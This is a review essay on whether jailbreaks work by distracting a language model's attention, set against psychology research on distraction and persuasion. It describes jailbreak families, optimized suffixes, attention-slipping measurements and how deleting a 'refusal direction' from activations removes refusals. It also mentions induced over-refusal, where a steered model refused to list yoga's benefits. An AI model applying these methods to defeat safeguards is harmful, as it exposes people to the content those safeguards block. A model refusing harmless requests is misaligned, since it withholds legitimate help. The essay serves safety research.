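# Jailbreaks as distraction, and what research on human persuasion predicts about defenses

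## What is a jailbreak, and what does attention mean in models and in people?

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some researchers explain jailbreaks as distraction. In their account, the text around the harmful request draws the model's attention away from it, so the model does not refuse. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied a similar-sounding problem in people, testing whether a distracted audience is easier to persuade and how to protect people against persuasion in advance. If models and people fail for similar reasons, the older research could help developers defend models. But the comparison depends heavily on the word "attention", which the two fields use for different things.

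### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it to hold a useful conversation and refuse harmful requests. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), this second stage relies on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization, which both adjust the model toward answers that people prefer.

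Plain harmful requests mostly fail against models with this training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 100 such requests to each of 13 chat models whose internals anyone can download and inspect, and the models refused nearly all of them. A jailbreak therefore adds something to the request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, divide a jailbreak into an "unsafe prototype", which is the harmful request, and a "jailbreaking context", which is the wrapper of text that the attacker places around the request to get the model to comply. With this division, researchers can test the distraction idea by measuring how much the model draws on each part.

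The main families of jailbreak differ in what the wrapper consists of and where it sits. An optimized suffix is a string of characters, usually unreadable, that a search program finds and that goes after the request. Role-play templates surround the request with a persona or a fictional scene. Many-example attacks place many conversations in which an assistant complies before the request. Persuasive appeals use tactics people use on each other, such as claims of authority or urgency. An earlier catalogue that Giarrusso and colleagues build on lists forty such techniques.

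One of the seven families in their taxonomy, "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment", is named after the distraction hypothesis. They describe it as covering complex or overwhelming contexts that divert the model's attention from its safety constraints. But they classified attacks by reading the prompts, without access to the model's internals, so the label is a reasonable guess about the mechanism rather than a measurement of it.

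How often jailbreaks work depends heavily on the model. Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the harmful content. Arditi and colleagues report that, on 159 harmful requests, suffixes optimized for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B. Templates written by people succeeded 0.1% and 28.4% of the time. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, searched about 10,000 attack samples for cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. They found 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3-8B. Most wrappers fail, so a theory of distraction has to explain the failures as well as the successes.

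### Attention weights

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, and updates that list layer by layer. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between tokens, and its attention weights determine how much one token draws on each of the others.

Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, set out the standard calculation. The head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it takes that token's query *q* and multiplies it with the key *k* of each available token, which gives a score *s*. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into weights *a*:

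$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps training stable. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1 because the denominator is the total of all the numerators. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

In this example, each word of the text "Birds can fly" is one token. When the model processes "fly", a head can draw on that token and the two before it. The three scores are 2, 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows the weights if a fourth token with a score of 3 is added before the others and their scores stay the same.

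| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight | Weight with a fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| can | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| fly | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| (fourth token) | 3 | 20.09 | – | 0.64 |

"Birds" keeps its score, but its weight falls from 0.67 to 0.24. Even an added word with a score of 0 would lower it to 0.61. In the same way, any wrapper, even a dull one, takes some weight from the request unless the request's own scores rise. A drop in the request's weight therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak does anything special, and a fair test of the distraction hypothesis has to compare the jailbreak with ordinary text of the same length.

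The weights also depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, as *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) explains. A standard head cannot attend to nothing, so spare weight collects on an uninformative token, usually the first in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in widely used models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons about training, cites a model in which the first token received 46.7% of the weight on average and 83% in one layer.

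Experiments in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trace the sinks to the sum-to-1 rule. A small one-layer model had to respond only when a trigger token appeared. With softmax, it put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without the trigger. With ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to add up to a fixed total, the model did the task about as well and the sink disappeared. So a very high weight can mean that the head has nothing to do at that position.

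A token's attention weight also doesn't determine how much influence the token has. *What Broke & Why* describes a design with a gate after the softmax, where the first token can keep 45% of the weight while the gate shrinks the head's whole output to almost nothing. In some recent models, the weights on the actual text can total less than 1, because a learned score that belongs to no token competes with the tokens' scores. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried this and found that the first token still acted as a sink in several heads.

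### The refusal direction

Attention weights determine where a head reads from. Whether the model refuses depends on what the heads and other components then write into the activations, and here Arditi and colleagues found a surprisingly simple handle. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the request, where the chat format hands over to the assistant. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

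$$r = \text{mean activation (harmful)} - \text{mean activation (harmless)}$$

If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages for the two kinds of request were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Real activations have many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The calculation gives one candidate for each layer and token position. The team tested the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal, which is the refusal direction.

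They tested it by removing the direction and by adding it. When they deleted the part of every activation that lay along *r* (in the toy case, this sets the first number to zero), refusals of harmful requests dropped sharply. When they added *r* to the activations on harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad knowledge test without the direction and 79.9 with it, though removal lowered its score on a test of common misconceptions by 2.3 points. Because the manipulation works both ways, this is causal evidence, which is much stronger than a correlation between activations and refusals.

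The result covers models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it may not extend to larger proprietary models. They also say they don't know what the direction represents. It could as easily be "harm" or "danger" as refusal.

Later work complicates this account. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful requests and, in parallel, of legitimate ones (over-refusal). *Minionese* (2026) reviews research that separates a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply.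 Yin and colleagues likewise found that some internal signals of harm persist when a jailbreak succeeds. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the original method, applying it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

According to the distraction hypothesis, certain attention heads read the harmful request and write the refusal direction into the activations at the end of the prompt. A wrapper draws those heads' attention weight to itself, which weakens the refusal direction, and the model complies. Arditi and colleagues saw this pattern with one suffix on one small model.

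### Attention in people

Psychologists don't fully agree on what attention is. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", and the limit is the important part for studying distraction. In his 1973 book *Attention and Effort*, Daniel Kahneman assumed that a person has a limited general capacity for mental work and can divide it among several activities at once. He gave the example of a driver who breaks off a conversation to make a turn. *Is Attention Really Effort?* (Bruya and Tang, 2018) examines Kahneman's book closely.

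Experiments show that people's attention is limited. Lindsay describes studies in which people who memorized a list of words while doing a second task had more trouble recalling the words later, although their ability to recognize them suffered less. Zhao and colleagues recount a well-known experiment in which half the viewers counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

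Some theorists propose several pools of capacity rather than one because, as *Dual-Task Performance* (2020) explains, a single pool can't account for interference between tasks that is often specific to particular mental processes. Bruya and Tang object to Kahneman's view that attention is effort, since people follow games and hobbies closely without finding it hard work. Both criticisms are consistent with the observation that a second task can impair performance on the first.

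Softmax weights somewhat resemble such a budget, because more weight for one token means less for the rest. Zhao and colleagues count this selectivity as a real similarity. But each token has its own weights, which sum to 1 in every head of every layer, and a second task in the prompt doesn't reduce that total. A longer input even brings more computation, since each added token has its own queries. People tend to take in demanding material a piece at a time, while a transformer processes its whole input in parallel. Engineers can also drop the sum-to-1 rule, as the ReLU experiment showed.

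Machine learning researchers took inspiration from psychology, but, as Lindsay notes, what they built does not always follow what is known about biological attention. The shared name is therefore no reason to expect an effect of distraction on people to appear when an attention head's weights shift. The two could still be similar, since tokens compete for weight and this competition could have effects like those of competition for mental capacity. To find out, one has to compare results from models and people.

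### Counterarguing and how psychologists measure it

In persuasion research, counterarguing means thinking of objections to a message while receiving it, and distraction can interfere with this. A listener busy with a second task may take in a speech but have too little mental capacity left to think of objections.

Nobody can observe counterarguing directly, so psychologists ask people for their thoughts. In the thought-listing technique, which Cacioppo and colleagues reviewed in *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content* (1997), participants write down what came to mind about a message, either while they receive it or soon afterwards. Raters then sort the thoughts into favorable, unfavorable and, in many studies, neutral. The sorting can be very consistent. In *Understanding lung cancer screening motivation* (2026), which used the technique on a screening invitation,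 agreement between the two raters was above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Think Unique* (2021), a study of resistance to persuasion, condenses the ratings into one number:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{favorable thoughts} - \text{opposing thoughts}}{\text{all thoughts}}$$

Someone who lists one favorable thought, four objections and one neutral remark scores (1 − 4)/6, or −0.5.

However, agreement between raters doesn't show that the objections caused people to resist the message. Miller and Baron (1971), in *On Measuring Counterarguing*, warned that measures of counterarguing could not establish this by themselves. A person who rejected the message for some other reason might think of objections only when the experimenter asks for them. Attention weights raise the same problem, since a shift that accompanies a successful jailbreak could be its cause or its by-product.

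One question is whether jailbreak wrappers weaken a model's refusal under the same conditions in which distraction weakens people's counterarguing. Another is whether the protections that help people resist persuasion also help models. Psychologists have tried warning people that a persuasion attempt is coming and giving them practice against weakened versions of the arguments. Researchers have tried counterparts of both on language models.

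## Does distraction make people easier to persuade?

Distraction makes people easier to persuade in some experiments and harder to persuade in others. The best-known explanation is that it disrupts the thoughts a person would otherwise have about the message, which makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. People's attitudes after a message often fit this explanation, but the thoughts they report fit it much less reliably.

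### The counterarguing hypothesis

In 1964, the psychologists Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played college students a professor's speech denouncing fraternities. Some students watched a film of the professor speaking. Others heard the speech while watching *Day of the Painter*, a funny, unrelated short film. Festinger and Maccoby predicted that the short film would keep students from thinking of replies and so make the speech more persuasive. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) reports that the speech did persuade the students who watched the short film more than it persuaded the others.

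A change of opinion doesn't show whether the students had fewer objections. Osterhouse and Brock (1970) used flashing lights to distract people during a message that went against their views, and counted their objections. The distracted listeners came up with fewer objections and changed their minds more. Other researchers played people audio feedback or had them eat while reading, and Freedman and Sears (1965) combined distraction with a warning.

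William McGuire, another psychologist, argued that distraction can also make people harder to persuade, because arguments persuade only people who take them in, and a distracted person takes in less. Two 1968 studies, one by Haaland and Venkatesan and the other by Vohs and Garrett, fit this account. In both, distraction reduced how much people remembered of a message and how far they accepted it.

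### Weak and strong arguments

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tried to explain both kinds of result with one principle. In their first experiment, 132 students heard either strong arguments for raising tuition or weak ones that were easy to object to. While listening, they tracked marks flashing on a screen, at one of four levels of distraction. The table shows how much each group agreed with the proposal afterwards. The eight scores average roughly zero, so a positive score means more agreement than was typical in the experiment.

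| Distraction | Weak case | Strong case | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.84 | 0.66 | 1.50 |
| Low | −0.46 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Medium | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| High | 0.23 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

Students accepted the weak case more with each increase in distraction. Acceptance of the strong case fell overall, though it rose slightly under low distraction before dropping by more than a point at the medium level. Without distraction, students responded very differently to strong and weak arguments, but by the medium level that difference had disappeared.

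The second experiment in the paper produced the same crossover. Stiff and Mongeau summarize the work as showing that distraction made listeners more accepting of a message that went against their views and less accepting of one that agreed with them.

Petty and his colleagues concluded that distraction suppresses the dominant response, which is the kind of thought, favorable or unfavorable, that a message mostly provokes in an undistracted person. Distraction therefore makes a message more persuasive if people would otherwise mostly object to it, and less persuasive if they would mostly agree. It can have either effect just by reducing how much people think.

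Suppose a weak message would normally provoke two favorable thoughts and six objections, and distraction halves both. The listener now has one favorable thought and three objections, so the surplus of objections falls from four to two. With a strong message the numbers are reversed, and the surplus of favorable thoughts falls from four to two. The thought-listing score subtracts objections from favorable thoughts and divides by the total number of thoughts, so it is −0.5 for the weak message with or without distraction. The score can't detect a reduction in thinking when both kinds of thought fall by the same proportion, although a simple count would.

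In the first experiment, the thought measures did not confirm the principle. If distraction suppresses the dominant response, it should mainly reduce objections among students who hear the weak case and favorable thoughts among those who hear the strong one. The interaction between distraction and argument strength that would show this pattern was not significant. The students' attitudes crossed over as predicted, but the experiment did not show that their thoughts caused this.

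The experiment gave stronger evidence against a rival account called effort justification. On this account, people tend to value what they have worked for, partly to convince themselves that the work was worthwhile, so a distracted listener might come to agree with a speech because it was hard to follow. Distraction should then increase agreement with both the weak and the strong case. It did increase agreement with the weak case, but it reduced agreement with the strong one, even though both groups had the same flashing marks to deal with.

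The crossover doesn't by itself rule out McGuire's account. Someone who misses most of a speech will miss the flaws in a weak argument as well as the merits of a strong one. Poor comprehension could therefore narrow the gap in persuasiveness between weak and strong arguments, even if distraction had no separate effect on counterarguing.

### Do distracted people object less?

Three years later, Romer (1979), in *Distraction, counterarguing and the internalization of attitude change*, used a more direct measure and reported that counterarguing increased with distraction, the opposite of what the counterarguing hypothesis requires. Romer noted that earlier evidence came from Brock's index, which counts objections after the message is over. That index did not rise or fall steadily across the wide range of distraction levels Romer tested. Romer concluded that the index correlates with attitude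 change but doesn't explain it, much as Miller and Baron had warned.

Romer also suggested why distracted people might seem easier to persuade. Participants in these experiments have to pay attention to a message and a distractor at once. They may pick up on cues about what the experimenter hopes to find (demand characteristics) or worry about how they are coming across. Either could lead them to report agreement they don't feel, even though the distraction keeps them from absorbing the message. This is plausible for a weak message. It is harder to reconcile with the drop in acceptance of the strong tuition case, since those students had the same task. The explanation could still hold if failing to absorb good arguments reduced agreement more than the pressure to agree increased it.

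In a 1986 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 38 studies, Buller found little support for the counterarguing hypothesis. Distractions unrelated to the message generally reduced attitude change, mainly by reducing comprehension, and the overall effect was "moderate at best". The meta-analysis also raised doubts about the measures of counterarguing, which may have been too poor to test the hypothesis fairly.

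Stiff and Mongeau add that distraction reduced comprehension more than it reduced counterarguing. It took a substantial distraction to impair comprehension enough to make a message less persuasive. They also point out that most distraction studies measure only counterarguments, if they measure thoughts at all. This makes it difficult to test the other half of the dominant-response principle, that distraction suppresses favorable thoughts about a good argument.

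The average effect also isn't a good test of the principle. If distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, a pooled result depends on how many of each the researchers used. A small average could mean that distraction does little, or that two larger effects partly cancel out.

Buller found a different pattern when the distraction was the speaker's own behavior, such as standing unusually close or using intense language. This shifts attention from the message to the speaker. It made credible speakers more persuasive and speakers with little credibility less persuasive, with average correlations of 0.15 and −0.10. These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in attitudes. The behavior had almost no correlation with counterarguing (0.00) or recall (−0.02), so it seems to have affected persuasion through people's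 opinion of the speaker.

Newer research is mostly about people who use several media at once. *Does Multitasking Increase or Decrease Persuasion?* (Jeong and Hwang, 2012) compared people who gave a message their full attention with people who were multitasking, including some who treated the message as their main task. Multitasking reduced both comprehension and counterarguing, which is consistent with both McGuire's account and Festinger's.

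Two later meta-analyses reached different conclusions about the net effect. *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes*, which covers 49 studies, found that multitasking harmed cognitive outcomes but made people more receptive to persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (2019) found that using several screens at once had no overall effect on attitudes toward advertising, although the result varied with the medium, the advertisement and the research methods. It identified attention, enjoyment and resistance as the processes behind the effects on memory and persuasion. A viewer who resists an advertisement less may also remember less of it, which could leave the advertiser no better off.

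### Time to think

In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built distraction into a broader theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration means thinking through the merits of a message's arguments. *Evidence That Unconscious Thinking Influences Persuasion Based on Argument Quality* (Handley and Runnion, 2011) summarizes the model as saying that people elaborate if they have both the motivation and the ability, and that strong arguments then persuade them much better than weak ones. Otherwise they rely on cues that take little effort to use, such as the author's expertise. Distraction reduces the ability to elaborate, so it should make argument quality matter less and these cues matter more.

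The model therefore predicts that distracted people will be worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which mostly helps people with weak arguments. It doesn't predict that distracted people will agree with everything. Researchers can test this by comparing responses to strong and weak arguments, without asking anyone to list their thoughts. Smith and Shaffer (1995) did this with recorded speech. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones at a conversational speed, but not at about 220 words a minute, which is too fast for most people to think the arguments through.

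*Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication* (Albarracin and Wyer, 2001) examined which part of this thinking distraction disrupts. 83 students had five minutes to read a newsletter once, with either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. They all heard quiet café noise, and the high-distraction group also heard a loud conversation between two students. Beforehand, to put them in a good or bad mood, the researchers had each student write about a happy or an infuriating experience and drink either Coke or bitter tonic water.

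In another experiment, 164 students went through the same procedure but had ten minutes with the newsletter. The table shows how much more favorable students were after strong arguments than after weak ones. Larger numbers mean that argument strength mattered more.

| Measure | 5 minutes, low distraction | 5 minutes, high distraction | 10 minutes, low distraction | 10 minutes, high distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
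| Attitude (−5 to 5) | 2.61 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Intention to vote for the exams (0 to 10) | 3.91 | 1.77 | 3.16 | 2.05 |
| Share voting for them in a straw poll | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

With five minutes, distraction sharply reduced the effect of argument strength on attitudes and intentions. The effect on votes was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. With ten minutes, none of the differences between the distracted and undistracted groups was statistically significant. Albarracin and Wyer concluded that the extra time had eliminated the effect of distraction on how thoroughly people processed the arguments.

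This is a reasonable reading, but the recovery was modest. Among distracted students, the effect of argument strength on attitudes rose by only about half a point, from 0.62 to 1.10. Among undistracted students it fell by more than one and a half points, so the two groups ended up alike mainly because argument strength now mattered less to the students who could concentrate. The paper attributes this drop to undistracted students using the extra time to rely more on what they already knew about exams and less on the newsletter. Distraction still made a sizable difference to the vote in the ten-minute experiment, though that difference could be due to chance. The two time limits also come from separate experiments, so something else may have differed between them.

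Distracted students also relied on their mood even when they had more time. A good mood raised their attitude toward voting for the exams by 1.79 points compared with a bad one when they had five minutes, and by 1.16 points when they had ten. Undistracted students showed no such boost. So an irrelevant feeling can influence distracted people's judgment even when they have time to consider the arguments.

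The five-minute experiment also gives some idea of where the thinking breaks down. Albarracin and Wyer used a standard formula for how people form an attitude toward an action:

$$A = \sum_i b_i e_i$$

Here *b* is how likely someone thinks a consequence is and *e* is how desirable they find it. Suppose a student gives higher graduate salaries a likelihood of 6 and a desirability of 4, and extra work a likelihood of 9 and a desirability of −3. The products are 24 and −27, which add up to a slightly negative attitude of −3.

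Argument strength affected distracted students' beliefs about the consequences in the newsletter about as much as it affected undistracted students' beliefs (2.10 points against 2.08). But the distracted students seemed unable to combine these judgments into an overall attitude. Among undistracted students, the products of likelihood and desirability explained an extra 6% of the variation in attitudes, beyond what the separate ratings explained. Among distracted students, they added almost nothing. The paper also reports no sign of the effect Festinger and Maccoby had proposed, in which distraction stops people from refuting a message's claims.

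In a preliminary test for the same project, undistracted students listed their thoughts after reading the newsletter. About 60% of the thoughts were unfavorable after weak arguments, compared with 46% after strong ones. Favorable thoughts were not clearly dominant for the strong newsletter, so the dominant-response principle would give only a vague prediction. Applying the principle requires first finding out what undistracted people think.

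Time may help only if people still have the arguments in front of them. Handley and Runnion played 144 students a similar message about exams at 220 words a minute. Some students gave their opinion immediately, some first had three minutes to think, and some first spent three minutes on a demanding memory task. Three minutes of deliberate thought did not make strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. Surprisingly, the memory task did, which the researchers attribute to unconscious thinking. But the overall interaction between the three conditions and argument strength was not significant, so the evidence for either conclusion is thin. The results do suggest that a pause after a message can't make up for playing it too quickly.

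### Confusing the customer

Stiff and Mongeau's textbook cites conversations with former salespeople, who said that planned interruptions were a normal part of their pitches. Most thought the interruptions helped. Kupor and Tormala (2015) found some support for this in five studies, in which they interrupted presentations by, for instance, having someone ask for directions or pausing a video as if it were loading. The interruptions led to more favorable thoughts and stronger intentions to act. Kupor and Tormala attributed this to curiosity, but Stiff and Mongeau think the interruptions may also have interfered with counterarguing.

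In the technique most similar to a jailbreak, the confusing element is part of the request. In *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence* (Davis and Knowles, 1999), sellers went door to door with note cards for a charity. They gave the price of a package as 300 pennies instead of three dollars (the disruption), then said it was a bargain (the reframing). Across four studies, between 65% and 90% of people bought cards after hearing both, compared with 25% to 50% in the control conditions. The technique needed both parts, in that order. In the last study, each seller learned only one script and didn't know about the others, which makes it less likely that the sellers' expectations produced the effect.

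Davis and Knowles assumed that most residents would like to help the charity and could use the cards, but didn't want to spend money or give in to someone at the door. The technique is meant to disrupt these reasons for saying no, so that the customer is more open to the suggestion that follows. Many other sales techniques add reasons to say yes.

The technique has worked for other researchers and other products. Fennis, Das and Pruyn used it in 2004 to sell lottery tickets and to make students more accepting of a tuition increase, and they tested it in two more field experiments in *Interpersonal Communication and Compliance* (2006). Kardes, Fennis and colleagues tried it on 147 supermarket customers in *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure* (2007). The seller offered a box of Christmas candy for 100 eurocents, paused for two seconds, then restated the price as one euro. Of the customers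 who heard this version, 65% bought the candy, compared with 44% of those who heard only the price stated normally and the remark about the bargain.

There are at least two explanations for why it works. In 2004, Fennis and his colleagues argued that the disruption distracts people and makes it harder for them to counterargue, as in the older research. Kardes and colleagues proposed that confusion is unpleasant, especially for people who dislike uncertainty, and that these people seize on the clear statement that follows to settle the matter. Psychologists call this desire for a firm answer the need for cognitive closure and measure it with a questionnaire.

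To test their idea, Kardes and colleagues asked 155 Dutch students to pay three euros to join a student interest group. Of those who heard the price in eurocents first, 30% paid, compared with 13% of the others. Among students with a high need for closure, the figures were 43% and 17%. Among those with a low need, they were 16% and 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A laboratory experiment with 137 American students tested the parts of the technique separately and together. In a video, a speaker asked for a tuition increase in one of three ways. The speaker gave the amount as 7,500 pennies, as $75 with the remark that this was a really small investment, or as 7,500 pennies followed by both the dollar amount and the remark. The table shows the results for students with a high need for closure. Attitude is the sum of six ratings and can range from 6 to 54.

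| Version of the request | Uncertainty about the decision | Attitude to the increase | Willingness to vote for it (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennies only | 14.55 | 14.25 | 1.60 |
| Dollars and remark | 11.46 | 20.69 | 3.42 |
| Pennies, then dollars and remark | 10.61 | 28.22 | 4.43 |

The students who heard the request only in pennies were the most uncertain and the most opposed. The confusing wording helped the speaker only when a clear restatement immediately followed. If confusion worked only by blocking objections, the students who heard just the pennies should have objected less too. The closure account explains this better, but the direct evidence that uncertainty causes the effect is weak, because the statistical test of whether the technique changed attitudes through uncertainty fell just short of significance.

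The full technique reduced these students' opposition to the increase but left them, on average, still slightly against it. Their average attitude score was slightly below the midpoint of 30, and their willingness to vote for the increase was below the midpoint of 5. These students had a real reason to oppose the request, whereas most of the technique's successes involved small purchases that people had little reason to refuse.

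## Do jailbreaks draw a model's attention away from the harmful request?

Researchers can read the attention weights of an open model, whereas psychologists can't observe what distraction does to a listener's thoughts. In the small models that researchers have examined, a harmful request usually receives less attention inside a successful jailbreak than it does alone. Some of this drop would happen with any added text. The best evidence that jailbreaks reduce attention further comes from experiments that keep the amount of text constant.

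### Early measurements

Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of jailbreak on two Llama-2 models in *Feint and Attack*, using 520 harmful requests. They treated verbs and nouns as the sensitive words and averaged the attention weight on them over all layers, heads and steps of the answer. The kinds of jailbreak with lower averages succeeded more often. On the 7B model, the average was 0.0096 for the least successful kind, which worked 28% of the time, and 0.0053 for the most successful, which worked 72% of the time.

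The pattern rests on only five data points, and the five kinds of prompt differ in length and in many other ways. A longer prompt leaves less attention for each word, so length could explain some of the pattern.

The same paper measured attention entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its weight more evenly. Entropy also depends on length. Weight spread evenly over 10 tokens has an entropy of 2.3, compared with 4.6 over 100 tokens. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, correct for this by dividing by the logarithm of the number of tokens, which gives 1 in both cases. But they don't consider the absolute value a reliable sign of risk, because harmless prompts can spread attention widely and short or encoded malicious prompts can concentrate it.

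### The attention rate

Hu and colleagues compare each request with itself. Just before the model produces the first token of its answer, they add up the weights that the last input token gives to the tokens of the harmful request. They do this for each head, with and without the wrapper, and divide:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{weight on the request inside the jailbreak}}{\text{weight on the request alone}}$$

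The attention rate is the share of a head's attention weight that falls on the request inside a jailbreak, divided by the share when the request stands alone. A rate of 1 means no change. If the share drops from 0.40 to 0.12, the rate is 0.3.

Hu and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the first experiment, a search program optimized a 60-token suffix over 2,000 steps. On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end, and it also fell on the other three models. The researchers call this decline "attention slipping".

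The drop also occurred in a model that usually resisted the attack. In a later experiment with largely the same settings, the suffixes succeeded 11% of the time on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. The attention rate therefore seems to drop in many failed attacks too, although the paper doesn't report the rates for failures and successes separately.

### How much of the drop is dilution?

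The softmax formula shows how far any added text would lower the attention rate. Let *R* be the sum of *e* to the power of the score over the request's tokens, *O* the same sum over the other tokens already in the input, such as the chat format, and *W* the sum over the wrapper. If the wrapper leaves the other scores unchanged, then

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{R/(R+O+W)}{R/(R+O)} = \frac{R+O}{R+O+W} = 1 - w$$

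where *w* is the wrapper's share of the weight. In the example above, a wrapper that took 70% of the weight would lower the request from 0.40 to 0.12 without affecting it any more than the rest of the input. This is the dilution problem.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. As *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out, added text can also change the queries and keys, and therefore the scores. The request's weight could fall by more or less than the formula predicts, or not fall at all.

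Ordinary text dilutes attention in practice. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe, by hiding unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increasing the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words. In the six guardrails whose attention it examined, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. It didn't fall when the text reached the same length through repetition of the unsafe passage. The dilution was much weaker than the 128-fold increase in length might suggest, so these models retain some ability to find unsafe text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a matching change in behavior. Llama-3 got worse at identifying harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

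Jailbreak wrappers also take attention weight from text unrelated to the request. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the weight on 13 tokens of system text that stay the same in every prompt. It fell from 0.383 to 0.225 when they added wrappers to requests, an attention rate of 0.59.

A fixed region like this can serve as a baseline. If the request's rate were 0.30 and the system text's rate were 0.59 in the same model, the request would have lost about half its weight relative to the system text. Hu and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and the two papers' numbers can't be combined to make one because the papers used different wrappers. In image jailbreaks, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) corrected for the number of tokens and found no shift in attention that explained which attacks succeeded.

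The suffix experiment controls for length because the suffix had 60 tokens throughout. The starting rate of 0.8 already includes the effect of adding those tokens, so the further drop to 0.3 must come from which tokens the search chose. According to the simple formula, the suffix's share of the weight rose from about 20% to about 70%.

Hu and colleagues then extended the test to rewritten templates and many-example attacks. In finished jailbreaks, they replaced randomly chosen parts of the wrapper (100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none of it) with the placeholder "x", which kept the length roughly constant. For all three families of attack, leaving more of the wrapper intact raised the success rate and lowered the attention rate. The many-example prompts contained only eight examples because of memory limits.

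This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the drop. But a coherent story probably receives more attention than a row of x's, whether or not it works as a jailbreak. A stronger test would replace the x's with harmless prose and compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

### Removing words one at a time

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured each token's influence on the result instead of its attention weight. They added an unfinished sentence about the text's intent, removed tokens one at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction for the missing word changed. They call this intent perception and express each token's importance as a share of the total.

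Their main example uses one five-word request and a 19-token suffix optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then gave the same prompt to the 13B version. The table averages their figures separately for the two harmful words and the three neutral ones.

| Input | Model | Each harmful word | Each neutral word | Whole suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 7B | 29% | 14% | – |
| Request alone | 13B | 29% | 14% | – |
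| With suffix | 7B | 7.5% | 7.3% | 63% |
| With suffix | 13B | 13% | 13% | 35% |
| With the suffix's halves swapped | 7B | 12% | 12.3% | 40% |

In the plain request, the harmful words matter about twice as much as the neutral ones. Adding the suffix removes this difference on the 7B model. On the 13B model, the suffix matters much less and the harmful words matter more again, which Lin, Li and colleagues describe as the model refocusing on those words. Suffixes made on the 7B model succeeded on only 1.4% of AdvBench requests when used on the 13B model.

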